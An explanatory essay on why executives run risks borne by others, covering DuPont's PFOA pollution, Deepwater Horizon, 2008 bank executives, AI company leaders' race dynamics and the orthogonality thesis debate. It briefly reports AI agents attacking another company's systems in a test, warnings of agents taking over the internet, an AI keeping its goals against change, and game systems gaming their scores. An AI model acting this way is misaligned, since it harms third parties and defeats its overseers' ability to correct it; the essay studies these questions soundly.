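Executives who served in the military may be more honest. In *Military CEOs*, Benmelech and Frydman (2015) found less corporate fraud under chief executives who had served. The armed forces may teach people to follow rules, or people who already follow rules may be more likely to join.

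### Who bears the risk?

Most of this research measures risks to people who have invested in a company or lent it money.

| Feature of the chief executive | What goes with it | Who mainly bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive score 1 SD higher | Extra debt worth about 2% of assets | Shareholders and lenders |
| Higher cognitive score | More cautious accounts | Lenders and suppliers (less risk) |
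| Pilot's licence | More debt, acquisitions and volatility | Shareholders and lenders |
| Moderate exposure to disasters | Debt ratio 3.4% higher | Shareholders and lenders |
| Extreme exposure to disasters | Debt ratio 3.7% lower | Shareholders and lenders (less risk) |
| Military service | Less fraud | Investors (less risk) |
| Performance-based ability 1 SD higher | Yearly chance of a violation up from 22.6% to 23.6% | Mostly workers |

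Shareholders have agreed to take a risk, and they can sell their shares or spread their money over many companies. They may want executives to be bolder. Cain and McKeon found no sign that acquisitions by executives who were pilots destroyed value for shareholders overall. A neighbour who breathes a factory's fumes has not agreed to the risk and gets no share of the profit. Workers accept some danger when they take a job, but not the extra danger when their employer breaks the law.

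Even Kutter's results mainly concern workers. Workplace safety accounted for 69% of the violations, and the analysis of ability did not separate these from violations that affected neighbours or customers. The study also counted violations rather than injuries, so a blocked fire exit could count as much as a fatal explosion.

Risks to shareholders can spread to other people. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets loses $30 million. If it owes $20 million, its shareholders bear the whole loss. If it owes $80 million, the shareholders lose everything, its lenders lose $10 million, and its workers may lose their jobs. A company with large debts may also spend less on safety. Kutter cites earlier research in which workplace injuries and safety violations increased when companies took on more debt or were short of cash. In another study Kutter cites, injuries were more common under overconfident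 chief executives.

Executives who are careless in one way are not always careless in others. Kutter found that executives with more safety violations had, if anything, slightly fewer financial violations. An executive's record with investors' money therefore does not reliably predict how safe the workers are.

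## Why do capable executives in hazardous industries run risks that others bear?

Statistics can show which executives break more rules, but not what they were thinking. Lawsuits and official inquiries sometimes uncover memos, test results and emails from the time of a decision. These records can help show whether executives cared too little about other people (a low w), underestimated the danger (a low p), expected to escape punishment (a low q or L) or had a lot to gain (a high b).

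Such cases cannot show whether abler executives endanger people more often, because investigators study companies where something went wrong or where people fear that it will, and rarely report on managers who prevented harm. The executives described here ran large or technically difficult businesses, so they were probably cleverer than most people, but there are no published test scores for any of them.

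### DuPont and PFOA

From 1951 to 2013, the American company DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River and buried it in unmarked landfills. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's decisions from thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits.

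DuPont made its most important decision at a meeting in May 1984. By then, its scientists knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, killed dogs, and built up in human blood without breaking down. In 1981, the company had monitored seven pregnant women who worked with PFOA, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers away from the chemical but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984, it sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and found PFOA in the samples.

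The heads of nine business units considered whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and the company more than doubled its production.

Shareholders gained from this, and so did senior executives, who held about 1.5 million share options. About 70,000 residents who drank the local water bore the risk. By 2012, doctors had diagnosed 3,500 of them with at least one of six conditions that an independent panel of scientists linked to PFOA, although some would have fallen ill anyway.

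### When did polluting pay?

An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. To compare costs that fall in different years, Shapira and Zingales convert them all into 1984 values. A dollar due in the future is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
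| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |
| Harm to local people's health | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont later paid | About $100 million |

Burning the waste would have preserved the profit and prevented harm worth almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator. The health estimate is deliberately low, since it leaves out damage to the environment and to anyone outside the six nearest water districts.

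The company's own calculation was different, because it would pay penalties rather than the full cost of the harm, and only if someone held it to account. Leaving out damage to its reputation, DuPont saved money by not burning the waste if

$18.8 million > q × $100 million

This is true whenever q, the chance of punishment, is below about 19%.

The penalties were small in 1984 values mainly because they came so late. In the mid-2000s, DuPont agreed to pay about $470 million for settlements, a health study and medical monitoring. In 2017, it agreed to pay about $670 million more to settle 3,500 lawsuits. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, $670 million due in 33 years was worth only about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had expected to pay the full $1.14 billion immediately, polluting would have saved it money only with a chance of punishment below about 2%.

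Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's executives must have thought the chance of the company being held to account was below 19%, because that took several unlikely events. For example, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies agreed to represent a family of farmers whose cattle had died. West Virginia's highest court had also just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Four independent events with a 50% chance each would all happen only about 6% of the time.

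This argument is weaker than it looks, because although any particular route to discovery seems unlikely in hindsight, the executives had to consider every route, including a different lawyer or an employee who talked to a newspaper. Other companies' behavior is better evidence. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency briefly let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Many companies had evidently kept quiet and escaped punishment.

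### Did DuPont's executives care too little or know too little?

A low chance of punishment explains why fear of lawsuits didn't stop the executives, but people who cared about the neighbours might still have bought the incinerator. Suppose the executives thought there was a 5% chance of punishment. With Shapira and Zingales's figures in millions of dollars, the rule from the first section says that they pollute if

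18.8 > (w × p × 369) + (0.05 × 100)

Here p is how likely they think it is that PFOA will do this much harm.

| Chance of harm the executives believe in (p) | They pollute if w is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 3% | 1.25 |

The decision to pollute doesn't by itself prove that the executives were callous. If they thought there was a 3% chance of harm, they could have cared equally about the neighbours and the company and still polluted. Had they been certain of the harm, they would have polluted only if they gave the neighbours less than a twenty-fifth of the weight they gave the company.

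The memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels, although it omits important findings. Shapira and Zingales accept that DuPont was uncertain how dangerous PFOA was, and they found no clear evidence that senior executives consciously decided to harm people. But the company was careful with its own staff. The executives heard that workers' exposure was within strict limits, while the memo contains no such assurance about the neighbours.

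DuPont also avoided finding out more. In 1991, its scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail. When tests near the plant found more PFOA than the company's own limit of 1 part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150.

Someone who cares about the neighbours and is unsure about the danger has a good reason to pay for a study, because the answer could save lives, while someone who cares only about penalties may prefer not to know, because the study could become evidence in court. DuPont's later conduct fits a low w better than an honest mistake. This conduct is weaker evidence about the people at the 1984 meeting, since different executives may have made the later decisions.

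Those who made the decision in 1984 also had little to fear personally, so for them L was close to zero. By the time news of the pollution spread, they had died or retired, or the press did not mention them, even though the company eventually paid over a billion dollars.

The ability of DuPont's executives may have helped the company avoid punishment for so long. DuPont helped shape the 1976 law on toxic chemicals, under which regulators could not restrict a chemical already in use unless they had evidence of substantial risk, and the company held most of that evidence. It later hired former senior regulators to handle its dealings with the Environmental Protection Agency.

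### Deepwater Horizon

Executives can also endanger people by misjudging a risk that would ruin them too. In April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and millions of barrels of oil spilled into the sea. The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011.

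Workers had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal it, then tested the seal by releasing the pressure in the well. If the seal had been sound, the pressure would have stayed low, but it kept rising. The people in charge of the test accepted a mistaken explanation for this, and when a second pipe showed no flow, they concluded that the well was safe. The commission found that there was no standard procedure for running the test or interpreting the result.

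The people who made this mistake were on the rig and shared the danger, as a driver does, so indifference to other people cannot explain it. They would hardly have carried on if they had thought that the well was about to explode, so their mistake was to underestimate p, the probability of an accident.

Managers on shore were not in danger, and they had a reason to hurry because the rig cost about $1 million a day. BP, for example, sent home a team that could have checked the cement. The commission concluded that many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved time and money, whether or not that was the intent. Its chief counsel said he had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety.

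A day's delay has an obvious cost, while a slightly higher chance of an explosion is hard to see unless someone has the job of estimating it. The commission criticised BP for lacking an adequate system to check how late changes to its plans affected safety. Managers who never ask for such an estimate are not blameless, but they can save money on one decision after another without feeling that they are risking anyone's life.

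Even a completely selfish company should have asked how much danger its shortcuts added. The Deepwater Horizon disaster cost BP more than $60 billion. If the shortcuts saved, say, $10 million, they were worth taking only if they raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 1 in 6,000 (10 million ÷ 60 billion). DuPont's executives could benefit from running a risk they understood, but BP's shareholders would have been better off if its managers had understood the danger and slowed down.

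### Bank chief executives in 2008

Bank executives who took large risks before the 2008 financial crisis lost a great deal of their own money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis, and found no sign that they had hedged by making side bets that pay out if the shares fall. A chief executive who knew that his bank was about to collapse would probably have done one or the other, so the losses suggest that most of them believed their banks were safe.

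Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that banks did no worse in the crisis if they paid their chief executives more in share options. If anything, banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. This is plausible because shareholders can profit from risks that are bad for society as a whole.

Suppose a bank has $5 billion of its shareholders' money and borrows the rest of its funds. It considers an investment with a 90% chance of making $3 billion and a 10% chance of losing $30 billion. On average the investment loses $0.3 billion. But shareholders cannot lose more than their $5 billion, so on average they gain (0.9 × $3 billion) − (0.1 × $5 billion) = $2.2 billion. Lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, lose $2.5 billion on average. A chief executive with a large shareholding has a reason to make this investment even if he knows the odds exactly.

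Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that executives' pay led banks to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. They quote *The Wages of Failure* (2010), in which Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, and concluded that the influence of pay "should not be dismissed but rather taken seriously". Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that top executives took about $1.4 billion out of Bear Stearns and $1 billion out of Lehman in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

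An executive could lose a fortune in 2008 and still have made more than he would have at a more cautious bank. Suppose he took $20 million a year out of a risky bank for eight years before his remaining shares became worthless, making $160 million in total. At the more cautious bank, he might have taken out $10 million a year and kept shares worth $50 million, for a total of $130 million.

This reply shows that executives could profit from taking risks, but not that they knew how large the risks were. Their failure to sell is still good evidence that they didn't expect the crash when it came. It is weaker evidence that they thought their banks were safe in the long run, because they may have expected to sell in time. Pay may also have affected their beliefs, since someone who earns $20 million a year while house prices rise has little reason to look for evidence that prices will fall.

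### What the heads of AI companies say about the danger

Unlike the executives of DuPont, BP and the banks, several heads of AI companies have said, in effect, that their products might kill everyone. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of "annihilation" at 20% in a podcast interview in February 2025. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

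Amodei no longer likes to give a single number for the chance that things will go wrong. In a CNN interview in September 2026, which DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?* quotes, he said there was some chance but that "it's not all that high". He thinks a figure such as 10% makes the outcome sound random, when it depends on what people do. He said the chance of disaster is very low if companies and governments take the right path, but could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong one.

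He is right that the danger depends on people's choices, but anyone deciding whether to build AI still has to guess what those choices will be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the industry takes a path with a 1% risk of disaster and a 20% chance that it takes one with a 30% risk. The overall risk is then (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 6.8%, and someone who thinks in terms of paths is still accepting that risk.

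In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems during a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

Some employees of these companies are at least as worried. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's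 Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

### Why do they build it anyway?

Amodei's first reason is that AI could do enormous good. He believes that it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many of the people whom AI endangers could also benefit from it, which was hardly true of DuPont's neighbours. But the people AI endangers have not agreed to the risk, and people would probably disagree about how large a chance of death to accept for a cure.

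Amodei also argues that if careful companies don't build AI, authoritarian governments or careless companies will. He thinks a leading company can influence the others, for example by showing that safety attracts good staff, and he calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the strategy works best for the leading company, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

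Whether the strategy is justified depends largely on whether Anthropic's influence on safety outweighs the extra speed it causes. Suppose there would be a 20% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist. With Anthropic, the chance might fall to 18% if the influence on safety is the bigger effect, or rise to 22% if the extra speed is. Two people who care equally about everyone on Earth (w = 1) could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to found the company.

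In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy is not worth its risks. He says Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing to build AI far more capable than people, and that its safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others without being in the lead. He thinks Amodei has to believe that good management can make the danger small, because nothing else would justify what Anthropic is doing.

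Anthropic's leaders also stand to become very rich. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Quartz reports that Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an earlier essay.

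Amodei benefits financially from believing the reasons he gives for running Anthropic, as the bank executives benefited from believing that their banks were safe. This doesn't show that he is insincere, since a sincere person and a greedy one could both run Anthropic and give the same reasons. A better test of sincerity is whether the company gives up money when its stated values require it to. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

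Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is worth more if people with no stake in the company can see the evidence. He has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and by November it had begun working with them. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Fear of lawsuits does little to deter companies from risking the largest disasters. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so once the damage exceeds that amount, further damage costs it nothing more, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. But extinction would also kill the heads of AI companies. Like the people on the Deepwater Horizon, they share the danger, so they cannot be going ahead because they expect to escape it. They must think that the danger is small enough, that the benefits are worth it, or that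 staying out would not make anyone safer.

### Why neither of two rivals holds back

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories disagree about what should happen next, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory from Google thinks that deliberately controlling the pace could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

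This pressure can put companies in a prisoner's dilemma like the ones described earlier. Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, must each decide whether to spend a year testing a new AI system or rush it out.

1. If they release at the same time, they earn $50 billion each. If only one rushes, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion.
2. If both test, there is a 1% chance of a disaster. Each company that rushes adds 5 percentage points.
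3. A disaster would cost each company $200 billion, which is everything it has, and would cost everyone else $10 trillion.

If both test, each can expect $50 billion − (1% × $200 billion) = $48 billion. The other results follow in the same way.

| Choice | Alpha expects | Beta expects | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | $48 billion | $48 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
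| Only Alpha rushes | $68 billion | $8 billion | 6% | $600 billion |
| Both rush | $28 billion | $28 billion | 11% | $1,100 billion |

Alpha and Beta can each expect $20 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does. If they care only about profit, both rush, and each expects $20 billion less than if both had tested.

Competition does not fully excuse Alpha. By rushing, it adds $500 billion to the expected harm to everyone else to gain $20 billion for itself. If it gave other people's losses even 5% of the weight it gives its own, it would test its system whatever Beta did.

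The excuse is much better if one careless company is enough to create the whole danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 11% whether one company rushes or both do. If Alpha is sure that Beta will rush, testing costs Alpha $30 billion and protects nobody. Even a company that cared about strangers as much as itself would rush. But if Alpha is sure that Beta will test, rushing gains Alpha only $10 billion and adds $1,000 billion to the expected harm to others, so almost any concern for other people is enough to stop it from rushing.

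In the early 2000s, 3M told DuPont, which it supplied with PFOA, that it would stop making the chemical. DuPont then started making PFOA itself, so 3M's decision did not stop the harm.

Most arguments for building AI because rivals would do so anyway assume that one careless company is enough to cause a disaster, even if the others hold back. This is plausible if the main danger is that someone loses control of a very capable system. It is less plausible for smaller disasters, such as separate cyberattacks by different companies' systems, because each company that holds back prevents some of the damage.

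If one careless company is enough to cause harm, companies that care at all about the public mainly need to trust each other. Independent evaluators could help by confirming that each company tests its systems. If companies care only about profit, trust is not enough, because each still gains by rushing when the other holds back. They would need a law with penalties larger than the gain, which is $20 billion in the first example and $10 billion in the second.

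In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would include independent audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but governments may not want one. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the United States and China each believe that, they face the same choice as Alpha and Beta, with no government above them to impose a penalty.

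## Does better reasoning lead to better values?

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon would probably have stopped work if they had judged the danger correctly. A better judgment of the danger might not have been enough at DuPont, because its executives would also have needed to care about the plant's neighbours. Reasoning can correct a person's beliefs about danger (p). Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it can also increase the weight (w) she gives to other people's losses.

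### Socrates, Kant and Singer

Socrates thought that nobody does wrong knowingly. In Plato's dialogues, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Everyone wants what is good for them.
2. Doing wrong harms the wrongdoer, because it damages his soul.
3. So anyone who does wrong is mistaken about what is good for him.

On this view, virtue is a kind of knowledge. A landlord who understood her own interests would replace a dangerous boiler even if she cared nothing for her tenants. Many people doubt the second premise, since the landlord saves $10,000 by keeping the boiler and may feel no guilt. Aristotle objected that people often do things they know are bad for them, such as having another drink. Socrates explained such cases by saying that near pleasures look larger than distant ones, so the drinker has misjudged their size. But this seems untrue of someone who regrets the drink while pouring it.

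Immanuel Kant based morality on consistency. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that a rational person acts only on principles she could want everyone to follow. In one of his examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his plan works only because other people are more honest. Similarly, if every landlord hid dangerous boilers, tenants would insist on an inspection before moving in.

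The landlord could accept all this and still keep quiet about her boiler, as long as most other landlords are honest. Kant would call her irrational, but a critic could say she is merely unfair. Kant did not think clever people are morally better. He wrote that intelligence can become extremely harmful in someone without a good will, and that ordinary people can recognise their duty without studying philosophy.

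In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to show that even a selfish person must respect others. She needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so Gewirth argued that she must claim a right to them. Her only basis for this claim is that she has purposes, so she must grant the same right to everyone else who has purposes. But she could agree that she needs freedom and deny that needing something gives her a right to it.

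In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that reasoning can extend people's concern beyond their own group. On his account, evolution has given people some concern for relatives and for those who return favours. People who live in groups also have to justify their conduct to each other, and "because it's good for me" will not persuade anyone else. They have to offer reasons that an impartial person could accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than those of others in the group. Once they reason this way, they have no good grounds for stopping at the edge of the group, so their concern can spread to foreigners and eventually to animals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it may travel further than they intended.

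This is a plausible account of how some people came to oppose slavery. But someone can offer impartial reasons in public and ignore them in private, like an executive who praises safety but cuts the safety budget. Singer's argument works best for people who dislike being inconsistent. That dislike is a motive, and a person can be very good at spotting inconsistencies without being much bothered by their own.

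### Would a better mind find moral truths?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a better reasoner might discover moral truths as she discovers mathematical ones. An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, makes an argument that comes down to four steps:

1. There are moral truths.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including more true moral beliefs.
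3. Believing that an act is wrong motivates an agent not to do it.
4. So extremely intelligent agents will probably act morally.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about motivation, because the landlord may know that endangering her tenants is wrong and want the $10,000 anyway. Philosophers call the premise about motivation moral internalism, and those who reject it are externalists.

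Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls it a "tall order" to assume together that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that moral realism would give humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing about values but would not guarantee it, because nobody knows exactly how either would discover the moral truths.

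Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among those who study the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. At least 59% of these specialists do not accept the whole argument, although a head count doesn't settle whether it is correct.

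The premise that intelligence brings true moral beliefs is also open to doubt. Skill at mathematics doesn't make someone a good judge of wine, and moral knowledge may likewise depend on experience. Someone who had never felt pain might not understand what is bad about it, however well she reasoned.

Even an agent that found the moral truth and acted on it might not be safe for people. Häggström discusses an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the only thing that matters morally is the total amount of pleasure in the universe. An extremely capable AI might then have a duty to rearrange all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. In that case, better values would make the AI more willing to harm third parties.

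### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume argued that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, people can use reasoning to learn what the world is like and how to get what they want, but they have to want something first. Learning that an old boiler could kill a family will move a landlord to act only if she already cares about the family or about what would happen to her afterwards.

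The orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to every possible mind. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An AI could therefore be very good at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

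Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why this definition matters. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom's thesis is about this kind of planning skill, so it can be true even if a fully rational person would have different goals.

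The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs do motivate people, an agent could have a stronger desire that overrides them, or could be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) points out that the thesis is literally false. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He sets such exceptions aside and defends the claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals.

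Armstrong argues that a designer can turn any measurable goal into a score and use the same methods to build a system that maximises it, whatever the goal is. To deny the thesis, someone would have to name a goal that no intelligent agent could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build such an agent. Humans already pursue an enormous range of goals. Armstrong also lists scientists with very different characters, from the humane Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran a Japanese biological warfare unit that killed prisoners in experiments.

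### Would an intelligent agent change its goals?

People sometimes reconsider what they want out of life, and a better mind might do this better. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear AI because of the orthogonality thesis rely on two meanings of "intelligence". They imagine a mind like ours but better at everything when they warn that AI could escape human control, but a mind that only looks for ways to reach a goal somebody has given it when they say that AI could have any goal. A person who had grown up wanting only to make paperclips could ask whether this was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that surpassed people at everything else could not ask the same question.

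Häggström replies that such a mind could ask the question but would have only its present goal as a standard for answering it. An agent that wants paperclips will see that wanting something else would lead to fewer paperclips, so it will normally keep its goal.

The landlord could reason in the same way. Suppose someone offers her a pill that would make her care about her tenants as much as herself. She now gives their losses a tenth of the weight of her own, so putting off the new boiler is worth $3,000 to her, which is the $10,000 she saves minus $7,000 for the risk to them and the possible penalty. The pill would make her replace the boiler, leaving her $3,000 worse off by her present values. The better she is at foreseeing this, the more firmly she will refuse the pill.

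Real people rarely know their own goals this clearly. Someone may take up charity work to impress a friend and end up caring about the people she helps. Häggström suggests that human goals are flexible partly because people are confused about what they want. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal. That would be false if the realists' assumptions all held.

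### Possible, easy or likely?

People often run together three claims about intelligence and goals, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| Almost any goal can go with high intelligence | Proof that many ordinary goals are impossible for an intelligent agent |
| Every such combination is equally easy to build | One goal that is harder to give an intelligent agent than another |
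| Intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in practice | A reliable tendency for more intelligent agents to have certain goals |

The thesis itself is only the claim about what is possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents it modestly, as the claim that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" that it will have any particular goal. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has also described a stronger form, in which there is "no extra difficulty" in the existence of an intelligent agent with one goal rather than another. Bostrom does not go this far. He notes that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may be hard to build, and he thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values.

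The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and good values. Suppose intelligence and generosity correlated at 0.5, far more than the studies of people suggest. Then about 96% of people with an IQ of 145 would be more generous than average. The thesis would still be true, because the other 4% would show that high intelligence can go with below-average generosity. The name causes confusion because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

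*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an intelligent AI that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic, because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms make good decisions. This is a reason to expect some connection between intelligence and values in evolved minds, but it does not show that a mind without that connection is impossible. Evolution also favoured decisions that helped an organism survive and reproduce, and those decisions may not help strangers.

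Bostrom and Armstrong give little evidence about what is likely. In a note to an online version of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong explained that he wanted people who assume a clever AI would be moral to give positive arguments for their view. That is reasonable, but someone who is sure that a clever AI would be immoral needs to argue for that too.

### Dung and the realists

Dung defends the thesis against the arguments from reflection and moral realism. An extremely intelligent AI might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics, but in his view it would have no motive to act on those answers unless doing so served a goal it already had.

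Internalists may object that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without some motivation to avoid it. Dung answers that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about how intelligent agents will behave. If a professor of ethics gives sound advice but feels no inclination to follow it, an internalist will say that the professor is only using the words and isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong. An internalist would say the same of an AI that announced "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, so, as Dung observes, the internalist view is not reassuring.

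A realist can argue that if pain really is bad, such an AI, which can only repeat the words "pain is bad", has failed to grasp a fact, and that a better mind should grasp more facts. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. For example, a child who learns to predict how people will react has to learn what hurts them, and may come to care about their pain. If the two abilities develop together, a very intelligent agent without moral concern would be possible but rare.

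Each side relies on a premise that the other rejects. Dung assumes, much as Hume did, that nothing can motivate an agent unless it serves a goal the agent already has. The realist assumes that high intelligence brings moral understanding and the motivation to act on it, not just skill with moral language. The dispute is about which abilities and motives develop together, so defining intelligence differently won't settle it.

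Dung's positive evidence comes from AI training. Designers can train a system to maximise almost any score, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles. He leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world skills whatever score it was trained to maximise. He also allows that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI but not in people.

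### Intelligence and moral reasoning in people

If intelligence leads people to moral truths, more intelligent people should at least reason better about moral problems. The evidence is mixed. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, describes several studies in which gifted children scored higher than others on tests of moral reasoning. In one, gifted pupils seemed to reach a fairly advanced stage earlier than others their age. But another study found that high academic ability did not consistently predict scores on the Defining Issues Test, the questionnaire about moral dilemmas described earlier.

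Many of these studies are weak. Some researchers treated "gifted" as if it meant "intelligent" without explaining how children qualified as gifted. One Spanish study compared 21 high-ability children with 23 others and relied on an unnamed professional's judgment instead of an intelligence test.

Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) gave 129 German children aged 6 to 8 an intelligence test and showed them picture stories about stealing sweets, hiding someone's property, picking on someone and refusing to share. The children said how the wrongdoer would feel and why. Their intelligence scores ranged from 82 to 145 but had no relation to their moral reasoning or to how much guilt they expected the wrongdoer to feel. The intelligence test covered only one kind of reasoning, and the result may not hold for adults.

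Age sometimes matters more than intelligence. In a 1956 study, highly intelligent children scored better than average children on two of four measures of moral judgment, but older children of average intelligence outscored younger, brighter ones. This fits the idea that people learn morality partly from experience.

Brain injuries provide a harder test of Railton's suggestion. The review describes patients who had damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal language and intelligence but never learned moral rules. They stole, behaved in sexually aggressive ways and did not respond to punishment. However, such injuries are very rare, and general intelligence and moral understanding may still develop together in healthy people. Railton cites evidence for his view, including cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

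### From reasoning to conduct

People who reason well about morality don't necessarily behave well. Among the Mexican students who played the prisoner's dilemma, scores on two tests of moral reasoning had no clear link with overall cooperation. Ethics professors are a stronger test of this claim because they reason about right and wrong for a living.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, found that American ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other departments. They asked the professors about voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with their mothers and eating meat. They also checked some behaviour directly, for example by sending professors emails that appeared to come from students and counting the replies.

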